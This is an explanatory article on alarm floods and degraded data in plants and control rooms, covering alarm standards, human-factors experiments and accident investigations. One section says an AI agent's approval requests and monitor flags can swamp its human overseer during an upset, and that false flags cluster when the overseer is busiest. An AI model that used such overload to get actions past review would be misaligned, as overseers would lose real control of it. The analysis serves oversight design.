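# How AI agents and their human overseers behave under alarm floods and degraded information

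## What are alarm floods and degraded information?

An alarm flood is a period in which warnings about a plant, a patient or a computer system arrive faster than the person on duty can handle them. Information is degraded when some of the data behind the warnings are missing, late, frozen, contradictory or false. The two often occur together because a fault that sets off alarms can also disable instruments. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers in oil refining, chemicals and power generation, who have published guidance on alarm systems since the 1990s. It now also applies to AI agents, which read alarms, act on them, and send their own requests to their human supervisors.

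A distillation column is the tall vessel in which a refinery separates liquids by boiling point. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) lists the first three alarms that occur when a pump feeding the column stops: one for the failed pump, one for low flow at its outlet and one for low discharge pressure. All three report the same event. The tank upstream then fills because nothing draws from it, the level at the bottom of the column falls, and temperatures drift. Automatic controllers open or close valves to compensate until the valves can move no further. Other equipment shuts itself down, and each shutdown triggers more alarms. After a few minutes the operator's screen lists several dozen alarms, all caused by one broken pump. The operator has to trace these symptoms back to the pump, a task called root-cause analysis, while new alarms keep arriving.

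### What counts as an alarm

In a process plant, "alarm" has a narrow meaning. The usual definition comes from ISA-18.2, the American alarm management standard published by the International Society of Automation (ISA). According to ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), the standard defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". By this definition, a message that a standby pump is available is not an alarm, even if it is useful.

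In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands, who have both chaired the ISA committee that wrote the standard, say that plants commonly use alarms to make operators "aware" of things, which violates the definition of an alarm. They recommend a separate category, the alert, for conditions that require only awareness, and a separate list to show them. Engineers use the term rationalization for reviewing every configured alarm to decide whether it should exist. It is not uncommon for this review to eliminate half of a plant's alarms.

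A nuisance alarm is one that is false, repeats or needs no action. Some nuisance alarms chatter, which means they switch on and off as a reading hovers around its limit. VanCamp gives three activations within a minute as the most common test for chattering. Others are stale, which means they stay on the screen for more than a day. Dunn and Sands mention one that had been standing for 13 years. According to VanCamp, in many control systems as few as ten of the many thousands of alarm sources produce about 80 percent of the alarms the operator sees.

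Many alarms are backed by an interlock, an automatic protection that acts at a fixed limit without operator action. On a tank, the high-level alarm comes first and gives the operator time to cut the inflow. If the level keeps rising, the interlock trips and stops the filling. Dunn and Sands use this order to work out how much an alarm matters. They assume that the interlock works, so the consequence of missing the high-level alarm is an interlock trip, not an overflow. If the interlock is broken or absent, missing the same alarm is much more serious because the tank can overflow.

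### When a busy period becomes a flood

By convention, an alarm flood starts when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a flood from ending at every brief dip in the rate. Both figures appear in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the IChemE Safety Centre, an industry group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers. VanCamp traces the rule to EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association.

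Suppose an operator receives 3, 14, 8, 6 and 4 alarms in five successive ten-minute periods. The flood starts in the period with 14 alarms, continues through the next two periods, and ends when the count drops to 4, so it lasts thirty minutes. VanCamp considers a simpler definition equally acceptable, in which a flood is any ten-minute period with more than ten new alarms. By that definition, this flood lasts ten minutes. Two plants can compare their reported "time in flood" only if they use the same definition.

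The table combines the targets from VanCamp, Dunn and Sands, and the IChemE Safety Centre. Each target applies to one operator or one operator's console.

| Measure | Usual target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | about 144, at most 288 |
| Average alarms per hour | about 6, at most 12 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1, at most 2 |
| Share of time in flood | below 1% |
| Priority of the alarms that sound | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

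The first three rows express the same rate in different units, since twelve alarms an hour is two every ten minutes and 288 a day. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target is one alarm per ten minutes because an operator needs that long to assess the situation, act, and see the process turn around before the next alarm. Dunn and Sands add a third threshold of thirty alarms an hour, above which the load is very likely too demanding. The time-in-flood target of one percent still allows about seven hours of flood in a thirty-day month.

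Alarm priority is meant to help the operator decide which alarm to handle first when several arrive together. Engineers usually assign it based on how severe the consequence would be if nobody acted and how much time there is to act. The 80/15/5 split keeps top-priority alarms rare because the label wouldn't help operators choose if half of all alarms carried it.

An average alarm rate can hide floods almost completely. VanCamp describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, above the target of 12 but below the 18 at which many sites would act. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 outside them, which implies that floods took up only about 9 percent of the operator's time but produced more than half of all the alarms. VanCamp writes that in poorly performing systems, peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common.

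### Where the numbers come from

EEMUA 191 came first, in 1999, as a guide rather than a standard. ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it in 2014 as IEC 62682. ISA used IEC 62682 as the starting point for its 2016 edition, and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) then adopted changes from that edition. Dunn and Sands chaired the ISA committee and led the work on the first IEC edition. When the three documents agree on a target, it is mostly because they share a history, so their agreement should not count as three separate findings.

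The current editions are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), the second edition of the IEC standard (December 2022), and the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA planned to start on a successor in 2023 but has not yet replaced its 2016 text. The new EEMUA edition aligned its terms with the two standards, as the trade magazine PWE reported in *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), and added material on remote sites.

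The targets are recommendations, not legal limits. The IEC uses "shall" for what a plant must do and "should" for what it recommends, and the title of its summary table of performance figures includes the word "recommended". The standards still matter when something goes wrong because, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*, the US workplace-safety regulator and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark.

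People who work closely with these numbers are fairly cautious about them. Dunn and Sands write that "not everyone agrees with these numbers" and that the type of process and the difficulty of the response also affect what an operator can manage. VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA committee, says the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and wants more research on human performance to test them. The IChemE Safety Centre designed its table around large plants with a central control room and advises others to calibrate it. Ten alarms in ten minutes is a sensible threshold, but there is little reason to expect an operator's ability to cope to change sharply at that point.

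### Five ways for data to go bad

*A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis* describes the basic form of an alarm as a signal that changes from 0 to 1 when a measured value leaves its normal range. If the measured value is wrong, the alarm can sound for no reason or stay silent when the operator needs it. EEMUA's guide has headings on telemetry, measurement validation and operating with degraded systems. Sorting the failures by what has happened to the data is more useful for comparing people with AI agents, and the column with the failed pump can illustrate each kind.

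Information is missing when a cable breaks and the column's level reading goes blank, or when somebody has switched an alarm off. Dunn and Sands warn that an alarm can stay out of service for years, and that plant staff often discover this only after the event it should have prevented.

Late information was correct when the instrument recorded it. A slow link from a remote pumping station might deliver readings five minutes late, so the operator sees normal flow through a pump that has already stopped.

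A frozen reading stays the same while the process changes. If the level transmitter sticks at 52 percent while the column empties, a low-level alarm set at 20 percent never sounds.

Information is contradictory when two sources cannot both be right. For example, one gauge shows a vessel's level at 20 percent and another shows it at 80. The operator knows that something is wrong but not which gauge to believe, and the two readings call for opposite actions.

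False information is wrong from the start but looks plausible. For example, a flow meter that has drifted out of calibration shows a steady 40 cubic metres an hour when the pipe carries 25. An intruder could produce the same reading by tampering with the signal.

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. A blank field is visible, and so is a disagreement between two gauges if both are on the same screen. Late, frozen and false readings look like normal ones. An operator can detect a late reading by checking its time stamp, provided the clock is right. A frozen reading may show up as a perfectly flat line, because live measurements usually jitter a little. A false reading may be impossible to detect without a second, independent measurement. During a flood the operator has little time for any of these checks, and will find it hard to notice that a stuck transmitter has silenced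 one alarm while forty others are sounding.

Correct data can also produce a useless alarm. Some control systems raise an alarm whenever a pump is not running, even if the operators stopped it on purpose. In one survey that Dunn and Sands cite, about 30 percent of stale alarms were on equipment that was idle because nobody needed it. Better sensors would not have helped, because the readings were accurate and the fault was in the alarm's design.

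### Agents, overseers and four places for a flood

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to read data and take actions, step by step, through software tools. In a plant, the tools might let it change a controller's target or start a pump. In a computer system, they might let it restart a service or edit a configuration file.

*OperAItor* (2026) tests agents of this kind on a benchmark chemical process with 22 configured alarms, a small setting by industrial standards. Pump trips have the highest priority. If a fault gets worse, it triggers an alarm, then an interlock, then a full plant stop. Acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the process and does not clear an interlock. One equipment fault can trigger several alarms at once, when the ordinary controllers have already used up their range trying to compensate. An agent or human operator who treated each alarm as a separate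 problem would be addressing symptoms instead of their cause.

The overseer is the person responsible for watching an agent and stopping or correcting it. Overseers often control agents through approval prompts, which pause the agent until a person allows or refuses a particular action. Passing a decision from an automatic system to a person in this way is called escalation. An interlock acts when its limit is reached, regardless of what the agent or the overseer has decided.

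Once an agent and an overseer share the work, the failed pump can cause a flood in four places.

The agent may read an alarm flood too. Software can take in several hundred lines of text at once, so the human limit of ten alarms in ten minutes does not apply to it. But it can still have difficulty finding the one cause behind the alarms, and the stuck level transmitter is still a problem.

The overseer may face an alarm flood on the control-room screen. Even if an agent handles the first response, the alarms will still appear there unless somebody also decides which ones the overseer no longer needs. If the agent filters the alarms, the overseer depends on its selection.

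Approval prompts can also pile up. To recover from the pump failure, the agent may ask to start the standby pump, cut the heat to the column, reduce the product flow and reset a tripped unit. After each request, the agent stops work until the overseer answers, and the level in the column keeps falling while it waits. Answering quickly shortens the delay but leaves less time to check whether the action is right.

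The last place is the stream of flags from a monitor, a program (often a second AI model) that watches the agent and reports suspicious behaviour. An agent that is recovering a plant makes many unusual changes in a short time, and it may look much like a misbehaving agent to a monitor tuned on quiet days. False flags are therefore likely to cluster when the overseer is busiest.

All four streams can rise together because they have the same cause, and the last three go to the same person. If an overseer receives six alarms, four approval prompts and two flags in ten minutes, twelve items need that person's attention, but the alarm log records only the six alarms, which do not count as a flood. The industrial measures count only alarms, and EEMUA lists prompts among the functions that resemble alarms but are not alarms. A plant could therefore meet every target in the table while its overseer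 was overloaded.

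## Why do people miss more as warnings multiply?

An operator can miss a warning because there is no time to deal with it (saturation), because most earlier warnings turned out to be empty (learned discounting), or because attention has lapsed (declining vigilance). People often call all three "alarm fatigue", but they arise under different conditions. Saturation takes only a few minutes of heavy traffic and affects even an operator who trusts every alarm. Discounting grows as an operator sees more empty warnings, even when there is time to spare. Vigilance declines when almost nothing happens.

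### Saturation

Suppose an operator needs one minute to read an alarm, work out what it means and act on it. Ten alarms in ten minutes then take all the operator's time. If fifteen arrive every ten minutes, five are waiting after ten minutes, ten after twenty and fifteen after half an hour. If *a* alarms arrive each minute and the operator can clear *c*, the backlog after *t* minutes is (*a* − *c*) × *t*.

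The backlog also outlasts the flood. If forty alarms arrive in ten minutes and then none, the operator clears ten during the flood and needs another half hour for the rest. Some of those will have needed action within five minutes.

Alarms start to queue before the operator is fully busy, because they arrive unevenly. If alarms arrive at random and each takes a fixed time *s* to handle, queueing theory gives an average wait of *s* × ρ / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of the operator's time that alarms occupy. With one-minute alarms, the average wait is half a minute at 50 percent load, two minutes at 80 percent and nine and a half minutes at 95 percent. Waits during an upset are longer than the formula predicts, because the alarms come in bursts.

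The one-minute figure has some basis in observation. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe a study in which Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) analysed video of operators handling upsets in simulator training. From the frequency and duration of the operators' actions, they estimated about 49 seconds per alarm. Earlier workload research advised against occupying people for more than 80 percent of the available time, so each alarm would need about 61 seconds (49 divided by 0.8). This supports the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, but the researchers calculated the figure from a model and did not raise the alarm rate to see where performance broke down.

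Researchers at Louisiana State University used a pipeline simulator to test how alarm rates affect response times. In Uhack (2010), *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, 39 volunteers each completed ten scenarios. Response times were the same at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, and significantly longer at twenty. The experiment included no rates between ten and twenty, so it doesn't show where in that range responses begin to slow. A 2015 journal article with the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

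Those volunteers were students, but Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. The lowest rate allowed 40 seconds per alarm, which was ample, but the highest allowed only 20, and a queue formed. At 26 seconds per alarm, an operator would be able to keep up with about 23 alarms in ten minutes.

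The operators protected their response to important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones, which works only if the priorities are right. Experience also helped when alarms were more frequent. Professionals were about twice as fast as students at twenty alarms in ten minutes, though the two groups performed about equally at ten.

The laboratory figure of 19 to 26 seconds is about half the 49 seconds from simulator training, probably in part because the participants only had to answer alarms, whereas an operator in an upset also adjusts the process and talks to people in the field. Strobhar and Harvey, who wrote the Chemical Processing article, call the industry targets conservative, but add that an alarm rate means little unless the rest of the workload is known. According to a more cautious reference sheet in the magazine Chemical Engineering, ten alarms in ten minutes is possible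 only for short periods and simple alarms. Ten alarms in ten minutes is therefore a reasonable planning limit for a real upset, and twenty to thirty is closer to a ceiling for an operator who only answers alarms.

Plants often exceed both. Reising and Montgomery collected alarm data from 37 operator consoles, each for one month or more. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. The companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably worse. At 100 alarms in ten minutes, even an operator who needed only 26 seconds for each would still have more than three-quarters of them waiting at the end.

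### Why most warnings can be false even when the detector is good

People learn to discount warnings when most of them turn out to be false, which can happen even when a detector catches most dangers. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 events, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 90 percent of the dangerous events, so it gives 9 real warnings and misses one danger. It also flags 5 percent of the 990 harmless events, which adds about 50 false warnings. Only 9 of the roughly 59 warnings are real, so the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be real, is about 15 percent.

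The result depends heavily on how common danger is. The table uses the same detector throughout.

| Dangerous events per 1,000 | Real warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

When a plant becomes safer, its alarms therefore become less believable unless its detectors also improve. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value. Designers usually add to the problem by setting thresholds low, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that well over half of the conflict alerts in some air traffic control systems may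 be false.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Stanton et al. explain in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that after enough false alarms, a person's first guess is that the next one is false too. Psychologists call the resulting loss of response the cry-wolf effect, a term associated with Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. Stanton et al. also cite evidence that people regularly disable warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants.

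In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded at once when 39 percent or more of the warnings were real, and clearly slowed down when only 25 percent were. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured whether people responded at all. They gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 percent answered all or none.

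Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. When 25 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while a person who ignores every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. Matching also misses three-quarters of the real dangers, all of which could be caught by answering every alarm, though many of those responses would be wasted.

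The best policy depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless response. At a positive predictive value of 15 percent, there are 5.5 false warnings for every real one, so answering every warning is better than ignoring them all if a missed danger does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless response. In a refinery, it often does. An operator who ignores these warnings may therefore be making a bad decision even if they have judged the warnings' reliability correctly.

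*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) examined these choices in four experiments with 256 students. In a simulated chemical plant, containers passed a checkpoint about every ten seconds. A detector showed a red light for a suspected defect and a green light otherwise. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic. In every condition, the detector caught 80 percent of defects and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good containers. The researchers varied only how common defects were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10 percent to 90 percent.

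In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time answered only about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were true at least 70 percent of the time answered almost all. Individuals varied widely. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

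The second experiment let participants check the container before deciding. A check always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, participants checked most of them, and 98 percent of their decisions on alarms were correct. Nearly doubling the length of a check in the third experiment made little difference.

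In the fourth experiment, the researchers restored the shorter check but added a third task. Participants now ignored most of their alarms when only 10 percent were true, and three of the twelve in that group ignored more than 90 percent. This result is the most useful for understanding floods because it connects discounting with saturation. People investigated doubtful alarms while they had time, and many stopped when they did not. The participants were students who lost the same small payment for a missed defect as for needless rework, so the exact percentages should not be applied to control rooms.

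### Too little trust and too much

Meyer, whose work Wickens and Colcombe summarise, divided dependence on an alarm system into compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed dangers should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are separate. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no aid. Others had a perfect aid, one that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or one that missed 32 failures in 80 trials. Both faulty aids were right 60 percent of the time.

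The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than those with the miss-prone aid or no aid. Although their aid never missed a failure, they also tracked the target less accurately than the perfect-aid group while the aid was silent. False alarms damaged both reliance and compliance, while the miss-prone aid appeared to affect only reliance.

The size of this damage varies across experiments. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced trust in the green light. In the work of Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots tracked a target while an imperfect alert warned them of nearby aircraft. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss instead of one, the pilots complied less but did better on the tracking task. The rate of false alarms may explain part of the difference. The aid in the study by Dixon and colleagues sounded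 on 80 percent of the harmless trials, compared with 47 percent for the pilots' simple two-state alert. It would be wrong to conclude that false alarms are always worse than misses.

People can also trust an automatic system too much, accepting what it reports, or fails to report, without checking. This is called automation bias. The students whose aid was prone to false alarms accepted 35 percent of those false alarms even though the gauge was in front of them. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people whose alarms were 70 percent true made the right decision on 82 percent of them, compared with 98 percent in the group whose alarms were mostly false. People made more mistakes with the more reliable alarms because they followed them without checking.

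People showed the same bias when the detector raised no alarm. In one condition of the fourth experiment, 28 percent of green lights were wrong, yet busy participants checked only about 30 percent of them. Automation bias varies with circumstances, though. Dixon and colleagues warned students that their aid would miss failures. It then missed most of them, but the students caught about 95 percent of those.

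### Is there a level below which an aid stops helping?

In a 2007 review of published experiments, Wickens and Dixon concluded that people do worse with an aid than without it if the aid is right less than about 70 percent of the time. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold nearer 75 percent and note that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough. They estimated a crossover at 65 percent from 12 studies, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its positive predictive value. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency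 in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable. The two more reliable aids improved people's judgements, but by much less than they could have.

A more basic problem with using 70 percent as a design target is that it measures how often the aid is right across all events, including those where it correctly stays silent. The detector in the base-rate example is right about roughly 950 of 1,000 events, which makes it 95 percent reliable, yet 85 percent of its warnings are false. Rein and colleagues found that the aircraft software passed their threshold when they counted a large set of correct silences and failed when they counted none. Many of the experiments also made dangerous events far more common than they are in a plant, so a laboratory threshold is a poor guide to whether an operator will believe the next alarm.

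### Declining vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy showing that fully automating a task does not remove it from the operator's workload, because the operator then has to monitor the automation. People are relatively poor at monitoring for long periods.

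People searching cluttered images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, also miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and decide more readily that nothing is there. This can happen without any false warnings, so it is not a form of the cry-wolf effect.

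Control rooms differ from image searches, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. It is most plausible during quiet shifts, when an operator has to notice a slow drift before any alarm sounds. It could also matter in a flood, because an operator looking for the one alarm with a different cause among a hundred from a failed pump is searching for a rare target under time pressure.

### Why a real upset is different

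The experiments on discounting concern false alarms, but most alarms in a real upset are true. When the column's feed pump fails, nearly all of the dozens of alarms that follow are correct, although they share one cause. Some false alarms also occur, according to VanCamp, because alarm settings usually aren't adjusted when the plant changes operating state.

Suppose 60 alarms arrive in ten minutes and 6 of them are false. The positive predictive value is 90 percent, which would be excellent in any of the experiments. Removing every false alarm would still leave 54, more than five times what the operator can handle in that time at one minute each. If 50 of those 54 came from the failed pump and the system could show them as a single entry, the operator would have five items to handle.

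Positive predictive value therefore does not measure how useful the alarms in a flood are, because the fortieth alarm can be true and still add nothing to what the operator knew after the third. However, combining alarms risks losing details that usually look redundant but can distinguish one fault from another. Low flow with the pump stopped suggests a pump fault, while low flow with the pump running may mean a closed valve or a blocked pipe.

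False alarms on ordinary days can still do harm during an upset. An operator who has learned that a particular alarm is usually false might check it on a quiet afternoon, but during a flood the operator has no time to check and is likely to ignore it even if it is real.

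## What did accident investigations find?

Experiments can isolate one influence at a time, but laboratory volunteers know that their mistakes won't cause an accident. Much of the evidence about real emergencies comes from accident investigators, who reconstruct events from recorders, logs and interviews. Four accidents involved different combinations of alarm problems and bad data. A refinery operator faced an alarm flood and a false valve reading. An electricity company's alarm system stopped issuing alarms. An airliner's autopilot disconnected when its speed readings failed, and the pilots had to fly with the same bad readings. On another type of airliner, an automatic system acted on one faulty sensor and pushed the nose down.

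### Milford Haven, 1994: a flood and a false reading

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire on the crude distillation unit of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that staff shut down that unit and, during the morning, all the units of the neighbouring cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The explosion came about five hours after the lightning strike.

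The accident began with a valve on the debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. The valve should have let liquid out of the column, but *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) reports that it had failed shut while the control system showed it open. Pumps kept filling the column. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, a tall burner for unwanted gas.

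A vessel called a knock-out drum catches liquid on the way to the flare so that only gas reaches the flame. The drum originally had an automatic system that pumped liquid quickly to storage tanks, but years before the accident the refinery had changed it to a slow recycling system to lose less product. The drum overfilled, liquid entered an outlet pipe designed only for gas, and a corroded bend in the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached a source of ignition 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion injured twenty-six people but killed nobody, largely because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and took another nine to return to full capacity.

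The usual count, from HSE's full investigation report of 1997, is 275 alarms in about the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or about 25 a minute. The alarm list held about 20 entries a page, so at that rate new alarms filled a page every 48 seconds. The priorities did little to help operators choose between alarms, because the refinery used the emergency priority for only one alarm. Even at the pace of the operators in Buddaraju's busiest simulator runs, one person could have dealt with only about 25 of the 275.

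This is a clear case of saturation, but the alarm flood cannot explain the whole accident. The flood came at the end of an upset that had lasted for hours, and HSE criticises attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Marsh reports that staff were trying to restart a gas compressor while the alarms were coming in. The false valve reading would have misled even an operator with only one alarm.

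An operator could have detected the fault by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out. If 100 cubic metres an hour enter a vessel and none leave, the vessel is filling, whatever the valve indicator shows. But the control-room graphics gave no overview of the process, so the operator would have had to make the comparison from separate readings. Marsh recommends that control-room displays include this comparison, which provides an independent check on the valve without a second sensor on it.

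Recommendation 6 of HSE's 1997 report covers alarms and has three parts. Operators should be able to distinguish safety-critical alarms, including those on flare systems, from other alarms. Companies should limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. The ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

The third requirement goes furthest, because a refinery could have fewer alarms and sensible priorities, and an operator could still miss the one alarm showing that the flare drum was full. To meet it, the refinery would need an interlock that empties the drum or stops the inflow. Milford Haven had once had something close to this in the fast pump-out system. Marsh recommends that a critical high level in such a drum should promptly trigger the removal of liquid, fast enough to prevent an overfill.

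### The 2003 blackout: silence that looked normal

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and into Canada. About 50 million people lost electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy had lost its control-room alarms earlier that afternoon without its operators knowing.

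The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, puts the last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program apparently stalled while processing a single event. New data kept arriving, and the backlog overflowed the program's memory buffers. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.

With both servers down, operators' screens could take up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the normal one to three. Paper charts on display in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

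Most of FirstEnergy's grid data were still valid, and its computers kept collecting them and sending them to other organisations. The operators could have checked the lines on individual screens, but they had no reason to because they did not know the alarms had failed. The system had no alarm for that failure, and FirstEnergy had no map board, the large wall diagram that many grid control rooms use to show which lines are working.

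The table compares events on the grid with what FirstEnergy's operators knew. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, owned one end of the Star–South Canton line.

| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program stalls | They receive no more alarms and do not realise it |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | They see nothing |
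| 14:32 | AEP phones about the disconnection | They reply that they have no sign of it |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line fails | They see nothing |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again to confirm the 14:27 event | They reply that they have no alarms and see no problem |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line fails | They see nothing |
| 15:35 | Power plants and other control centres begin reporting disturbances | They suspect a problem, but on someone else's system |
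| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line fails and stays out | They learn of it from AEP four minutes later |
| 15:42 | One operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating | First clear recognition that the system has failed |

All three lines were carrying loads within their emergency ratings when they touched overgrown trees and failed. The operators spent 88 minutes without alarms before one of them told the computer staff that something was wrong.

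The operators relied too heavily on a quiet alarm system, treating its silence as evidence that no line had failed. Silence is strong evidence of that if the system reports 99 percent of line failures, but a dead system is silent whether or not a line has failed. The operators' reasoning would have been sound if the alarms had been working, and nothing in front of them clearly showed that the alarms had failed.

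The phone calls gave FirstEnergy's operators a chance to catch the error, because AEP measured the same line independently and its readings contradicted FirstEnergy's. The operators believed their own source, which had failed. The mistake may also have spread to AEP. A minute after the 15:19 call, AEP's staff decided to treat some of their own correct readings as a "fluke" and went to check other equipment.

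FirstEnergy's computer staff had better information than the operators. They received automatic pages as the remote terminals and both servers failed, and they would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. Investigators found no indication that the staff told the control room. When the staff restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in.

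When the two groups talked, they discussed a full restart of the system but decided against it, because the operators considered the grid precarious and would have had even less information until the restart finished. Restarting earlier, at 14:20, would have been much less risky.

The Midwest ISO was the regional coordinator responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy. At around 15:00, its analysis software showed several hundred potential violations of operating limits. It also received alarms when FirstEnergy's circuit breakers opened, but its operators missed them. Clicking on an alarm did not show which line the breaker belonged to, so operators had to look it up separately. Neither control room recognised the first line failure in time, because FirstEnergy had too little information and the Midwest ISO's was too hard to use.

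Earlier recognition might have limited the damage. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force simulated a deliberate cut of 500 megawatts to customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. The cut might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but it would have kept the next major line, Sammis–Star, in service.

The investigators did not treat the software fault as a sufficient explanation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, blames FirstEnergy's lack of procedures for keeping operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body, goes further by rejecting "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and placing responsibility on people and organisations.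 That seems fair in this case because the alarm program had failed before, and FirstEnergy had already decided to replace the whole system.

### Air France 447, 2009: a handover without a diagnosis

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were in charge. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

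At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, because the flight computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed. The computers also switched to a mode without the usual protections against flying too slowly. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Small corrections, mainly to keep the wings horizontal, would have kept the aircraft close to level.

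The copilot who was flying made large corrections and pulled the nose up, by as much as 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, which happens when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

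The central display showed the pilots that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the aircraft had lost its protections. It did not show the cause, which was that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. The list of messages also changed rapidly as new ones displaced old ones. As with the failed pump, the pilots had to infer the cause from its consequences.

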